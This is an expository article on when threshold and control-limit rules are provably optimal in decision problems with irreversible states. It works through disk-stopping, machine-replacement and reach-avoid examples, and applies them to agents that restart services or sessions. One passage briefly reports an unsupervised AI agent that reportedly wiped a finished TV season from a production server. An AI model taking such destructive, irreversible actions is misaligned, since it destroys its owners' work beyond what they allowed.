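# When simple threshold rules are provably optimal for AI agents guarding irreversible states

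## Threshold rules, irreversible states and what a proof of optimality says

A threshold rule is a policy that takes one action while a specified quantity is on one side of a limit, and another action once it crosses the limit. Two examples are "replace the part when its wear reaches 7" and "reorder when fewer than 20 units remain". Operations researchers have proved that, for some decision problems, no policy does better than the best threshold rule. They call the limit in machine replacement a control limit, and the rule for inventory an (s,S) rule. In several of these problems a mistake is permanent, such as a wrecked machine or a bankruptcy. AI agents that handle files, money and equipment now face decisions with the same structure.

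Suppose an agent runs simulations and stores the results on an unreliable disk. Each round adds results worth 10 units and carries a 5% chance that the disk fails permanently, destroying everything on it. The agent can move the results to safe storage only once, because the transfer retires the disk and ends the job. It has to decide when to make that transfer.

If the disk holds results worth $s$, one more round swaps a certain $s$ for a 95% chance of $s + 10$. That is a good trade if $0.95(s+10) > s$, which means $s < 190$. So the agent should stop once the disk holds 190, which takes 19 rounds. This only compares stopping now with stopping one round later, but in this problem looking further ahead gives the same answer. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter from a course on optimal stopping, gives a general version in which a burglar earns $\mu$ per job on average, gets away with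 probability $\beta$ each time, and loses everything when caught. The best plan is to retire once the takings reach $\beta\mu/(1-\beta)$.

### The decision in symbols

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions, rewards $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that depend only on the current state $s$ and action $a$. For the disk, the states are the possible stored values, plus "failed" and "retired". The actions are to continue or to stop. Stopping at stored value $s$ gives a reward of $s$, and continuing gives no immediate reward. The Markov assumption requires the stored value to contain everything about the past that bears on the future. This is false if disks run hot before they fail, because temperature then also helps predict failure.

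A policy fixes which action to take in each situation. A learned planner is a policy that comes out of training, or that a language model chooses step by step, with no fixed form imposed on it. The value function $V(s)$ is the best expected total reward obtainable from state $s$ onward, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

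In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected worth of wherever that action leads, given the best possible choices from there on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the disk the equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max\{\, s,\ \beta\, E[V(s+X)] \,\}$$

where $X$ is the value that the next round adds. There is no separate $\gamma$ because $\beta$ does its job. A constant chance of losing everything, which the agent cannot influence, has the same effect on the mathematics as discounting (*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* makes this point about the burglar).

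The Bellman equation also gives a way to compute $V$. Substituting any guess for $V$ into the right-hand side produces a new guess on the left. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, proves that for bounded rewards each such update multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$. Repeated updates therefore converge on $V$ from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.95$, ninety updates cut the error to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

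### States with no way back

A state is irreversible, or absorbing, if the process can never leave it. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of simulated robot tasks, use a slightly wider test: no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the states in which the task begins. If $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the chance of crossing over at step $\tau$, the chance of still being on the safe side after $t$ steps is

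$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} (1-\varepsilon_\tau)$$

and this goes to zero whenever the risk per step stays above some fixed positive number. A risk of one in a thousand per step leaves a 37% chance of survival after a thousand steps and under 1% after five thousand.

One of their experiments separates irreversibility from difficulty. A simulated robot arm learned to reposition objects on a table, with nobody to reset the scene. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. The researchers then put a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but no run ended with one permanently out of reach.

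Software agents face the same problem once they have tools. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can throw away, with an agent's wrong action, which changes something outside the conversation and may leave fewer ways to correct it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

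Irreversibility is often a matter of degree. Classical planning research calls an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the earlier state, and *POLAR* (2026) notes that later work turned this yes-or-no property into a graded one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if the compensation costs too much. A decision model has to distinguish these two cases, because an agent can weigh the cost of compensation like any other cost, but if it has no way to return, it loses every reward it could still have earned from the earlier state.

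### Thresholds and invariants

*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) describes a threshold policy, for two actions and states numbered in order, as "action 1 below $x^*$, action 2 from $x^*$ upward". A problem with 100 states has about $10^{30}$ policies that assign one action to each state, but only 101 of them have this form. If the best policy is known to be one of these, finding it only requires finding $x^*$.

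An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, such as "the account never drops below 100". It forbids some actions but doesn't determine which of the others to take, or when. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an agent with a checking component that computes the state a proposed action would produce, tests every invariant on that state, and applies the action only if all of them pass.

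The two ideas coincide when the state is one number and safety means staying at or above a limit. Suppose the balance must never fall below 100 and a purchase costs at most 30. Checking the worst-case balance after each purchase then allows a purchase exactly when the current balance is at least 130, which is a threshold rule. The optimal threshold may be higher, because 130 comes from the safety condition alone and the costs may justify a bigger reserve.

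If the state includes a second number, such as the bills due next week, the safe states form a region (a safe set) that a single limit on the balance usually can't describe. An invariant also needs a bound on the worst case. The disk has no such bound because any round can destroy everything, so the agent can guarantee that the results survive only by never using the disk. Otherwise, it can only weigh the gain of another round against the risk.

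### Why the advantage of acting changes sign only once

Most proofs that a threshold is optimal follow the same pattern. They first show that one Bellman update turns any function of a certain shape, such as one that only rises as the state rises, into another function of that shape. Repeated updates starting from such a function converge on the true value function $V$, so $V$ has the shape too, provided that the shape survives taking limits, as the usual shapes do. The proofs then use the shape of $V$ to show that the advantage of acting over waiting changes sign only once as the state increases.

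The disk problem is small enough to do in full. Let $W(s) = V(s) - s$, the amount by which the option to continue beats stopping now. The shape to assume is that $W$ never rises with $s$. Subtracting $s$ from both sides of the Bellman equation gives

$$W(s) = \max\{\,0,\ \beta\, E[W(s+X)] + \beta\mu - (1-\beta)s \,\}$$

Suppose the $W$ on the right never rises with $s$. Then $\beta E[W(s+X)]$ never rises either, $\beta\mu$ is constant, and $-(1-\beta)s$ falls, so the new $W$ on the left never rises. The starting guess $W = 0$ never rises, so by induction no later $W$ does. The long expression inside the braces is the advantage of continuing over stopping. It falls strictly as $s$ grows, so it crosses zero once, and the best policy is a threshold rule.

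The same equation gives the limit. $W$ is zero above the crossing point, and the stored value never drops back below that point because no round has a negative gain. The expectation is therefore zero at the crossing, which is why comparing just one round ahead was enough, and the equation reduces to $\beta\mu = (1-\beta)s$, or $s = \beta\mu/(1-\beta)$.

If a round can also corrupt old results, so that $X$ is sometimes negative, the argument for the threshold form still holds, but the formula for the limit does not. The stored value can now fall back to where continuing is worthwhile, so the expectation is no longer zero and the true limit is higher. One-step comparisons can fail more badly. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a toy case in which stopping pays 1 now, 0 after one round, 2 after two rounds and 0 from then on. An agent that looks only one round ahead stops now and gets 1,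 although it could get 2 by waiting two rounds. In a problem with a fixed last round, the one-step comparison is optimal if, once it favors stopping, it will favor stopping in every later round, whatever happens.

The general condition behind the single change of sign is increasing differences. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The condition is that for any two states $s' > s$,

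$$Q(s',\text{act}) - Q(s',\text{wait}) \ \ge\ Q(s,\text{act}) - Q(s,\text{wait})$$

so the case for acting never weakens as the state rises. If the advantage of acting in four successive states is −5, −1, 2 and 6, the best policy acts from the third state onward. If it is −5, 1, −2 and 4, the best policy acts in the second state, waits in the third and acts again in the fourth, and no single limit can express that. A sequence such as −5, −1, 3, 2 violates increasing differences and still crosses zero only once, so the condition asks for more than a threshold strictly needs. Proofs use it anyway because it survives addition and averaging, which is most of what a Bellman update does. A bare single crossing may not survive them.

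Applying this requires checkable conditions on the costs and probabilities. Bricker's *Monotone Optimal Policies* presents a theorem from Heyman and Sobel's 1984 textbook for problems with two actions, where the aim is to minimise cost and higher states are worse. Under either action, costs must rise with the state, and worse states must tend to lead to worse states. Both effects must be at least as strong under waiting as under acting. Because the problem is stated in costs, the inequality above flips, so the extra cost of acting must shrink as the state rises, a condition called submodularity. Krishnamurthy proves a version for any finite number of actions, in which the best action can move in only one direction as the state rises.

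When the only choice is to stop or continue, weaker conditions are enough for a threshold rule to be optimal. According to the lecture notes *Optimal stopping*, the gain from waiting one more step must move in one direction as the state rises, and higher states must tend to lead to higher states.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that fails them may still have an optimal threshold rule. The companion notes, *monotone mdps*, give inventory as the classic case. Neither the cost nor the value function is monotone in the stock level, but the best order size still never rises as stock rises, because the proof uses convexity in place of monotonicity. Krishnamurthy gives another example, about when to transmit packets over a fading wireless channel, where the standard conditions fail but a longer argument still proves that a threshold rule is optimal. *Interval Dominance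 based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (2022) relaxes the supermodularity conditions (increasing differences, when the aim is to maximise reward) and still obtains a policy that is monotone in the state.

### What "provably optimal" covers

By Light's theorem, a policy that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation in every state does at least as well on average as any other strategy, including randomised strategies and those that base each choice on the entire history. Those strategies include every learned planner working from the same information, such as a neural network trained on a million simulated disks or a language model that rereads its whole log before each step. If each round adds 10 and the disk fails 5% of the time, these planners can match the rule "stop at 190" but can't beat it on average, however capable they are.

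All of this holds only for the stated costs and probabilities. If the disk actually fails in 10% of rounds, the right limit is 90, and an agent that uses 190 saves 25.7 units on average instead of 34.9. A planner that had learned the true failure rate from experience would beat the "optimal" rule by more than a third, but so would the same rule with the limit corrected.

The proof also assumes that the objective is to maximise the average amount saved. Reaching 190 takes 19 successful rounds in a row, which happens about 38% of the time. An agent that follows the optimal rule perfectly loses everything in the other 62% of runs. An owner who finds that unacceptable has a different objective, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

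The state may also omit relevant information. If the disk heats up before it fails, a planner that reads the temperature can stop in time and do better than any rule that uses only the stored value. In general, a planner can beat a provably optimal rule only where an assumption fails or a parameter is wrong.

A planner that departs from the threshold hasn't necessarily found such a flaw. Pollack and Steimle (2024), in *The Implications of State Aggregation in Deteriorating Markov Decision Processes*, simulated a chronic disease with about a hundred levels of health, in which the best policy is provably to intervene at level 24 or below. They generated between 10 and 1,000 patient histories, used them to estimate the transition probabilities, and solved the estimated model exactly. Estimation error can destroy the policy's threshold form and create what they call a gray area, a band of health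 levels in which the recommendation switches back and forth between waiting and intervening. Merging neighbouring levels into coarser ones worked better when data were scarce, even though the finer model could in principle produce a better policy. A policy trained on a few dozen failures could plausibly show the same switching, so in a problem with a proven threshold, the data should be the first thing to check.

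## Replacing a machine whose wear can be seen

The disk in the previous section could fail only once, and that ended the job. The owner of a machine can usually buy another one, so a breakdown is expensive but not final. The owner has to decide whether to replace the machine before it breaks down or wait until it does. *On Optimal Policies for Multi-Repair-Type Markov Maintenance Models* (Hatoyama, 1979) traces the basic model of this choice to Derman in 1963, who used a simple cost structure. Kolesar then let running costs depend on wear, and *Minimum Cost Replacement Under Markovian Deterioration* (1966) gives the conditions under which a control limit is optimal in that version.

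At the start of each period an inspector finds the machine at some wear level $i$, from 0 (new) to $L$ (failed). If it still works, the owner can run it for another period. This costs $A(i)$ and moves the wear to level $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. Or the owner can replace it for a price $c$ and start the next period with a new one. A failed machine leaves no choice, and replacing it costs $c + K$, where $K$ is the surcharge for an unplanned stop. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the lowest expected total cost from each level satisfies

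$$V(i) = \min\Big\{ A(i) + \gamma \sum_{j} p_{ij} V(j),\ \ c + \gamma V(0) \Big\} \ \text{ for } i < L, \qquad V(L) = c + K + \gamma V(0)$$

The control-limit theorem states that some level $i^*$ exists such that running below $i^*$ and replacing from $i^*$ upward costs no more on average than any other policy. It needs these assumptions:

- The running cost $A(i)$ never falls as wear rises.
- A planned replacement costs the same $c$ at every wear level, and $K$ is not negative.
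- The machine has an increasing failure rate. For every level $k$, the probability $\sum_{j \ge k} p_{ij}$ of being at $k$ or worse next period never falls as $i$ rises.
- A replacement always gives a machine at level 0, whatever the condition of the old one.
- Inspections reveal the wear exactly, and the costs and probabilities stay the same over time.

The third assumption covers every level of wear, not only failure as its name suggests. For every cut-off $k$, a more worn machine must be at least as likely as a less worn one to reach level $k$ or worse.

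Whether a model meets this condition can depend on how the modeller labels the states. Bricker describes a machine that each period either gets a year older or breaks down and is replaced immediately. If the model records a breakdown as a jump to age 0, an old machine is more likely than a young one to be "new" next period, and the condition fails. Bricker fixes this by giving breakdowns their own state at the top of the scale. The condition then holds whenever the chance of a breakdown rises with age.

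### The proof

The proof follows the pattern from the previous section, starting from the guess $V_0 = 0$. The property to preserve is that every guess $V_n$ is non-decreasing in wear, meaning that more wear never lowers the future cost.

The flat starting guess is non-decreasing. Suppose $V_n$ is too. The expected future cost of running from level $i$ can be rewritten as a sum of steps:

$$\sum_j p_{ij} V_n(j) \;=\; V_n(0) + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[V_n(k) - V_n(k-1)\big] \sum_{j \ge k} p_{ij}$$

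Each square bracket is the extra cost of being at level $k$ instead of $k-1$, which is never negative because $V_n$ is non-decreasing. Each bracket multiplies the probability of reaching level $k$ or worse. The increasing failure rate ensures that none of these probabilities falls as $i$ rises, so the sum doesn't fall either. Without it, one of the probabilities could drop as wear increases and lower the sum.

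Adding $A(i)$ keeps the running cost non-decreasing, and the smaller of that cost and the constant $c + \gamma V_n(0)$ is also non-decreasing. The failed level costs at least as much as any working one, because an owner can always replace a working machine without paying the surcharge. So $V_{n+1}$ is non-decreasing, and by induction so are all later guesses and their limit $V$.

In the true Bellman equation, therefore, the cost of running never decreases as the wear level $i$ rises, while the cost of replacing is $c + \gamma V(0)$ at every level. Once running costs more than replacing, it also costs more at every higher level. The control limit is the first level at which running costs more.

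This last step also depends on the price of replacement being constant. Hatoyama allows the material cost of a repair to rise with wear, but then requires the running cost to rise at least as fast. Equivalently, for machines with a resale value, Bricker requires running costs to rise with age by at least as much as the resale value falls.

### A machine with four wear levels

Take a machine with levels 0 to 3, where 3 means failed. Running it has no direct cost and moves the wear as follows:

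| From level | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A planned replacement costs 3, a replacement after failure costs 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The machine has three working levels of wear, numbered 0, 1 and 2. From those levels in order, the chance of being at level 1 or worse next period is 0.2, 1 and 1, the chance of being at level 2 or worse is 0, 0.3 and 1, and the chance of failure is 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The failure rate is increasing because none of these chances falls as the current level of wear rises.

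The theorem leaves only a few candidate limits, so the owner can calculate the expected discounted cost of each. Starting from a new machine, the cost is 4.58 for replacing at level 1, 4.33 for replacing at level 2, 6.28 for waiting for the breakdown, and 30 for replacing even new machines. The best limit is therefore level 2. At level 1, running the machine is cheaper than replacing it (6.74 against 6.90), but at level 2 replacing it is cheaper (6.90 against 8.73).

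Putting off a bill of 6.90 by one period saves a tenth of it, or 0.69, through discounting. If the machine fails in the meantime, the surcharge of 7 adds 6.3 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 0.69/6.3, or about 10.9%. The chance is 10% at level 1, so waiting is only slightly better there, and 40% at level 2, where waiting is not worthwhile.

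That calculation looks only one period ahead, which is enough here because wear never reverses and the chance of failure rises with it. Ross (1967), in *A Markovian Replacement Model with a Generalization to Include Stocking*, proves a similar rule for an owner who minimises the long-run average cost per period and pays no surcharge for failures. If the machine can only deteriorate, the owner should replace it exactly when the expected cost of the next period, given that the machine survives, exceeds the best achievable average cost. Ross also shows that the optimal rule is still a control limit when unplanned replacements carry a surcharge.

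The choice between discounted and average cost can still move the limit. On average, a machine replaced at level 1 runs for 5 periods and then spends one period being replaced, so the owner pays 3 every 6 periods, or 0.50 per period. Replacing at level 2 costs 0.57 per period, and waiting for failure costs 0.91. Level 1 is therefore the best limit for long-run average cost. It is also the best limit under discounting once the discount factor reaches about 0.93, because postponing the payment then saves too little to justify a 10% risk.

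The theorem also doesn't justify every shortcut for finding the limit. A standard algorithm starts with some policy and improves it round by round, but Ross warns that it can pass through policies that aren't control limits even if it starts with one. *A Remark on Optimality of Control Limit Rules* (Lešanovský, 1986) uses a numerical example to show that two assertions in Kolesar's 1966 paper don't follow from the optimality of a control limit alone. When there are only a few wear levels, calculating the cost of every possible limit avoids the problem.

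The theorem still holds if a breakdown ends everything and brings a one-off loss $D$, as long as $D$ is at least the cost of a planned replacement and everything after it. This is because the proof only needs the fact that no other level costs more than the failed one. In the original example, a failure costs 13.9 in total (10 now and 3.9 in later costs). If failure is final and $D$ exceeds about 15.0, the limit drops from level 2 to level 1. It stays there however large $D$ becomes, since a machine at level 0 can't fail within one period.

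### When the wear scale is in the wrong order

Two rows now change. The machine moves from level 1 with probabilities (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and from level 2 with probabilities (0, 0, 0.95, 0.05). Level 1 is now dangerous, but a machine that gets through it is fairly reliable, as with equipment whose defects mostly show up early. The chance of failure at the three working levels is now 0, 0.4 and 0.05, so the failure rate is no longer increasing.

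| Wear level | Original: run | Original: replace | Changed: run | Changed: replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **4.33** | 6.90 | **4.58** | 7.12 |
| 1 | **6.74** | 6.90 | 8.19 | **7.12** |
| 2 | 8.73 | **6.90** | **4.38** | 7.12 |

The table gives expected discounted costs, with the cheaper action in bold. The best policy for the changed machine is to replace it at level 1 and run it at level 2, which can't be expressed as a limit on the wear level.

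An owner who starts with a new machine and follows this policy never reaches level 2, because every machine is replaced at level 1. The rule "replace from level 1 upward" therefore does equally well, and does worse only if the owner starts with a machine already at level 2. But if new machines can also skip the dangerous phase, so that the first row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0), the two rules no longer do equally well. The best policy has the same form as before and costs 3.16 starting from a new machine. The best rule with a single limit on the wear level is now to wait for the breakdown, which costs 4.02, or 27% more.

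Listing the levels in the order 0, 2, 1, 3 turns the best policy back into a threshold rule that runs the machine at the first two levels and replaces it at the third. When there are only two actions, any policy can be turned into a threshold rule this way, by listing every state where its action is "run" before every state where its action is "replace".

So the existence of *some* ordering with a threshold is trivial. The theorem is useful because the owner knows the right ordering before solving the problem, from the physical wear scale and a check on the transition probabilities. Reordering the levels doesn't make the theorem apply to the changed machine. In the order 0, 2, 1, 3, the chance of being at level 1 or failed next period is 0.2 from level 0 but only 0.05 from level 2, so the increasing-failure-rate condition still doesn't hold. The owner also could find that ordering only by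 solving the problem first.

The best policy can also stop being a threshold rule when the failure rate is unchanged. In this example, the transition probabilities are the original ones, but a planned replacement costs 8 from level 2, perhaps because badly worn parts seize up and take longer to remove. It still costs 3 from levels 0 and 1. The best policy now replaces a machine at level 1 but runs one found at level 2 until it fails (11.05 against 12.12 for replacing), because a planned replacement at level 2 saves too little compared with replacing after failure to justify doing it early.

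### Age, surroundings and repairs

The basic theorem assumes that only wear matters, so a ten-year-old machine must have the same prospects as a one-year-old machine at the same wear level. *Optimality of Control Limit Maintenance Policies Under Nonstationary Deterioration* (Benyamini and Yechiali, 1999) drops this assumption and lets costs and transition probabilities worsen with cumulative age as well. If replacement is the only maintenance available, the classic results generalise directly and the best policy keeps its control-limit form.

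The proof above shows what happens to the limit. Suppose ageing raises the running cost, and also the chance of reaching each level $k$ or worse. The same induction over both wear and age then makes the cost of running rise in both, while a replacement resets both and costs the same as ever. So the owner needs one limit for each age, and the limit can only fall as the machine gets older. (A rule that looks at age and ignores wear is a different policy, for machines whose wear the owner can't see.)

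Benyamini and Yechiali also consider repairs that reduce wear but leave age unchanged. The best policy can then have two wear limits, where the machine is run below the first, repaired between the two, and replaced above the second. Conditions analogous to those of the age-free model no longer guarantee that the best policy has this form, so they add more restrictive ones.

*Optimally Maintaining a Markovian Deteriorating System with Limited Imperfect Repairs* (Kurt and Kharoufeh, 2010) models a machine that can be repaired only a fixed number of times. Each repair restores it to its best condition but makes it wear faster from then on. One example is aircraft turbine blades, which a workshop can rework only so many times before scrapping them. Kurt and Kharoufeh run the induction over wear and the number of past repairs, and show that the minimum cost rises with both. The best policy divides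 the combinations of wear and past repairs into three regions, for waiting, repairing and replacing. With no repairs allowed, the model reduces to that of Derman and Kolesar.

Hatoyama's model has several repair shops and a limited number of spare machines, which can run while others are being repaired. The best policy is still a control limit on wear, with a separate limit for each combination of repair type and number of machines already in the shops. The limit is higher when the required repair is harder.

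The best replacement rule can also depend on the machine's environment. Kurt and Kharoufeh (2010), in *Monotone optimal replacement policies for a Markovian deteriorating system*, give sufficient conditions for the best policy to be a control limit in both the machine's condition and the state of a controlled environment. Flory, Kharoufeh and Abdul-Malak (2015), in *Optimal Replacement of Continuously Degrading Systems in Partially Observed Environments*, review an earlier model in which a component wears at a different constant rate in each environment, and the best policy has one wear threshold per environment. In their own model, motivated by wind turbines, the operator can measure the wear but must infer the environment from how fast the wear grows. The best policy is again a wear threshold, which depends on the operator's belief about the environment.

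In all of these models, a threshold rule is still optimal because the modellers added the missing variable to the state and then proved that more wear makes running the machine less attractive at each value of that variable. These guarantees don't apply to a single limit used for all ages or all weather.

### Merging wear levels

Wear is often measured on a continuous scale, such as the length of a crack, and the modeller must choose how many levels to divide it into. Pollack and Steimle, whose simulated disease appeared in the previous section, proved that merging neighbouring levels preserves the increasing-failure-rate property, one of the theorem's conditions. If the best policy for the original levels is a threshold, the best policy for the merged levels is too, provided that the merged groups are equal in size and the rewards for intervening don't rise too steeply from one group to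 the next. But a threshold in the coarse model doesn't guarantee one in the fine model.

Merging levels loses precision, because a threshold can then fall only on a boundary between groups. In the four-level machine, merging levels 1 and 2 forces the same action at both. The best policy is then to replace the machine when it enters the merged level, which costs 4.58 instead of 4.33. In the simulated disease, the hundred levels were merged into five groups of twenty. With more data, the estimated policies settled on level 20 instead of the true limit of 24, so patients at levels 21 to 24 had to wait too long. A boundary at 24 would have avoided this, but the modeller doesn't know in advance where the true threshold is.

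Their most practical result is an alternative to merging levels, which is to consider only threshold policies when solving the estimated model. With all hundred levels and no restriction, the resulting policies lost about 948 months of life per thousand patients relative to the true optimum on a small data set, and 218 on a larger one. Considering only threshold policies cut these losses to 285 and 88. Merging the levels into ten groups without the restriction gave losses of 505 and 426, so extra data helped the coarse model much less.

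Merging reduces the effect of noise by pooling data, and restricting the search to threshold policies reduces it by excluding policies that could look best only because of noise. Once the researchers imposed the threshold, merging lost its advantage. The theorem is therefore useful even to someone who plans to learn the policy from data. If its assumptions are credible, the learner should search only over thresholds. The disease in the simulation did have an optimal threshold, but for the changed machine above, the same restriction would have made the 27% loss unavoidable.

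### A cap on failures instead of a price

All of this requires a monetary cost for failure. An operator may be unwilling to say how much money a crash would cost, but willing to say that at most one machine in five may fail in service.

Models that limit the probability of failure are as old as models that penalise failure. Derman's *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure* (1963) maximises the expected time between replacements while keeping the probabilities of replacement through certain undesirable states under fixed bounds. Kolesar's *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment* (1967) shows that if the equipment ages, the best policy is a randomised control limit, which keeps the equipment running below some level of wear, replaces it above that level, and replaces it with a fixed probability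 at the level itself.

The original four-level machine shows why a replacement rule may need to randomize. Replacing at level 1 gives 5 periods of running per machine and no failures. Replacing at level 2 gives 8.3 periods, but a third of the machines fail. If at most 20% of machines may fail, the first rule is needlessly cautious and the second allows too many failures.

The owner can find the rule in between by linear programming. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the expected number of periods that each machine runs at levels 1 and 2. The chance that it fails is $0.1x_1 + 0.4x_2$, and the owner wants to maximise $5 + x_1 + x_2$ while keeping that chance at or below 0.2. A period at level 2 adds four times as much to the chance of failure as a period at level 1, but both add equally to the running time, so the best solution is $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$. The owner achieves this by running the machine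 with probability 5/6 at each inspection at level 1 and always replacing it at level 2. Machines then run for 7 periods on average.

Such a cap is equivalent to counting each failure as a fixed loss of service. At level 1, running for one more period adds an expected tenth of a failure. If each failure counts as the loss of ten periods of service, running and replacing are therefore equally good at level 1, and choosing between them at random does no harm. An operator who doesn't want to choose at random can count inspections instead. Allowing at most two periods at level 1 gives a 17% failure rate and 6.7 periods of running, slightly short of the optimum.

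The cap can also apply across a whole fleet, as in *Optimality of randomized strategies in a Markovian replacement model* (2002), which limits the long-run share of replacements that follow a failure. A randomised form of control limit again maximises the time between replacements.

None of these caps suits a failure that can happen only once. If each machine has a 20% chance of failing, the chance of ten machines all avoiding failure is 11%. For an irreversible event, the cap has to cover the agent's whole future, and then even a randomised control limit can be a very poor policy.

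*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries to maximise its chance of reaching a goal, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering a forbidden set of states. The paper compares stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities at every visit to a given state, with policies that may change over time.

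Their counterexample has three states: a start, a goal and a disaster. At the start, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or make an attempt. An attempt leaves it at the start 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the attempt leads to the disaster with probability $\beta$ and to the goal otherwise. Here $\beta = 0.05$, and the overall probability of disaster may not exceed 4.75%.

Any stationary policy that makes attempts with positive probability will keep making them until one ends in success or disaster. Trying less often only delays the outcome, so the eventual chance of disaster is 5% whether the agent tries at every step or once in a thousand. That is above the cap, so the only stationary policy allowed is to wait forever, which never succeeds.

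Suppose instead that the agent randomizes once, at the start. With probability 95% it keeps trying until it reaches success or disaster, and otherwise it never tries. The chance of disaster is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 4.75\%$, exactly at the cap, and the chance of success is $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%. As $\beta$ shrinks, with the cap set at $\beta(1-\beta)$, this chance of success approaches 100%, while that of the best stationary policy stays at zero.

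The agent doesn't need to remember the draw, because a policy that depends only on the current state and the time can produce the same probabilities. In this example, such a policy makes an attempt with probability 95% at first, 87% after ten steps and 9% after fifty. The agent doesn't need to randomize either. If it makes up to 28 attempts and then stops for good, it has a 4.74% chance of disaster and a 90.0% chance of success. This is also a threshold rule, but the threshold is on the number of attempts rather than the current state. As Omidi and colleagues point out, whether a policy is stationary depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

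For the general problem, Omidi and colleagues solve a linear program and use its solution to build a policy that starts with one stationary policy and switches once, at a random time, to another. In a six-state example that requires at least 85% safety, this policy reaches the goal with probability 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the usual method, which extracts a stationary policy from the same solution. The usual method is optimal if the safety requirement isn't binding.

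This problem doesn't arise for Kolesar's machines because replacing a machine ends its exposure to risk. An owner who replaces at level 1 with probability 1/6 at each inspection will soon replace the machine, which can then no longer fail. In the three-state example, waiting only postpones the risk. An agent under a lifetime cap therefore has to keep track of how much of its risk allowance it has already used if its cautious action postpones the risk rather than removing it.

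### Restarting a service or a session

An agent that looks after a long-running service can face almost the same replacement problem. Wear is the memory the service has leaked, running means leaving it up, a planned replacement is a restart at a quiet moment, and failure is a crash in the middle of other people's requests. If a planned restart causes 3 minutes of downtime and a crash causes 10, the original four-level machine is a usable first model, and the agent needs only a memory gauge and a limit. An operator who cares about average downtime over many months should have the agent restart at level 1, which minimizes that average. A discount factor of 0.9 per inspection would make the agent wait too long.

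For a service like this, most of the assumptions are plausible. The agent can read its memory use directly, and more leaked memory probably means a higher risk of a crash. The assumptions may fail right after a restart, when caches are empty and any mistake in a new configuration shows up. If crashes cluster there, the failure rate is high, then low, then high again, and the early high risk is no reason to restart. The agent can check this in the logs by counting, for each level of memory use, how often the service was at each higher level, or had crashed, by the next inspection.

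The model fits less well when a language-model agent must decide when to abandon a long session and open a fresh one. Wear might be the length of the conversation or the number of recent errors, but the assumption that replacement always costs the same is doubtful. A session that has run for hours holds decisions, partial results and knowledge of what has already failed, and a restart loses whatever the agent hasn't written down. That loss grows as wear increases. The machine that cost 8 to replace from level 2 had this structure, and its best policy was to replace early or, if that moment had passed, to keep running until the breakdown.

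If the agent saves its results and a summary of its reasoning after each step, a restart sets it back about as much late in a session as early on, and the assumption becomes roughly true. The new session must also start at level 0. It won't if the errors come from a corrupted file or from a misunderstanding that the summary carries over, and in that case restarting more often won't help.

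## Acting on age or warning signals when damage is hidden

The restart rule in the previous section required the agent to measure memory use. Without that measurement, the agent may know only how long the service has been running, in which case the best policy is to restart it at a planned age. Or the agent may see indirect signs of trouble, such as failed health checks, that also appear when nothing is wrong. The best policy is then often to restart once the probability that damage has begun exceeds a limit.

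### When age is the only information

Let $R(t)$ be the probability that a new unit still works at age $t$, and let $F(t) = 1 - R(t)$. The owner replaces the unit at age $T$ or when it fails, whichever comes first, and pays $c_p$ for a planned replacement or $c_f$ after a failure. Every replacement starts the same process afresh, so the long-run cost per unit of time is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length:

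$$C(T) = \frac{c_p R(T) + c_f F(T)}{\int_0^T R(t)\,dt}$$

Barlow and Hunter analysed this policy in 1960, and engineers still use the formula. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies it to computing hardware in space, where chips often become obsolete before they wear out. The planned cost $c_p$ must then include the loss from running outdated hardware.

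The hazard rate $h(t)$ is the lifetime's probability density at $t$ divided by $R(t)$. It measures how likely a unit that has survived to age $t$ is to fail in the next instant, per unit of time. Setting the derivative of $C$ to zero gives

$$(c_f - c_p)\,h(T^*) = C(T^*)$$

As in Ross's rule for observed wear, the owner should keep running the unit while the expected extra cost of letting it age (the left side) is below the best achievable average cost (the right side).

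Substituting the formula for $C$ shows when this equation has a solution:

$$h(T)\int_0^T R(t)\,dt - F(T) = \frac{c_p}{c_f - c_p}$$

The left side starts at zero and has derivative $h'(T)\int_0^T R(t)\,dt$, so it rises whenever the hazard rises. If the hazard increases without bound, the left side equals the right side at exactly one age, which is the best age. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) also uses this condition on the hazard. If the hazard rises but levels off too soon, the left side never equals the right side, and the owner should wait for the failure.

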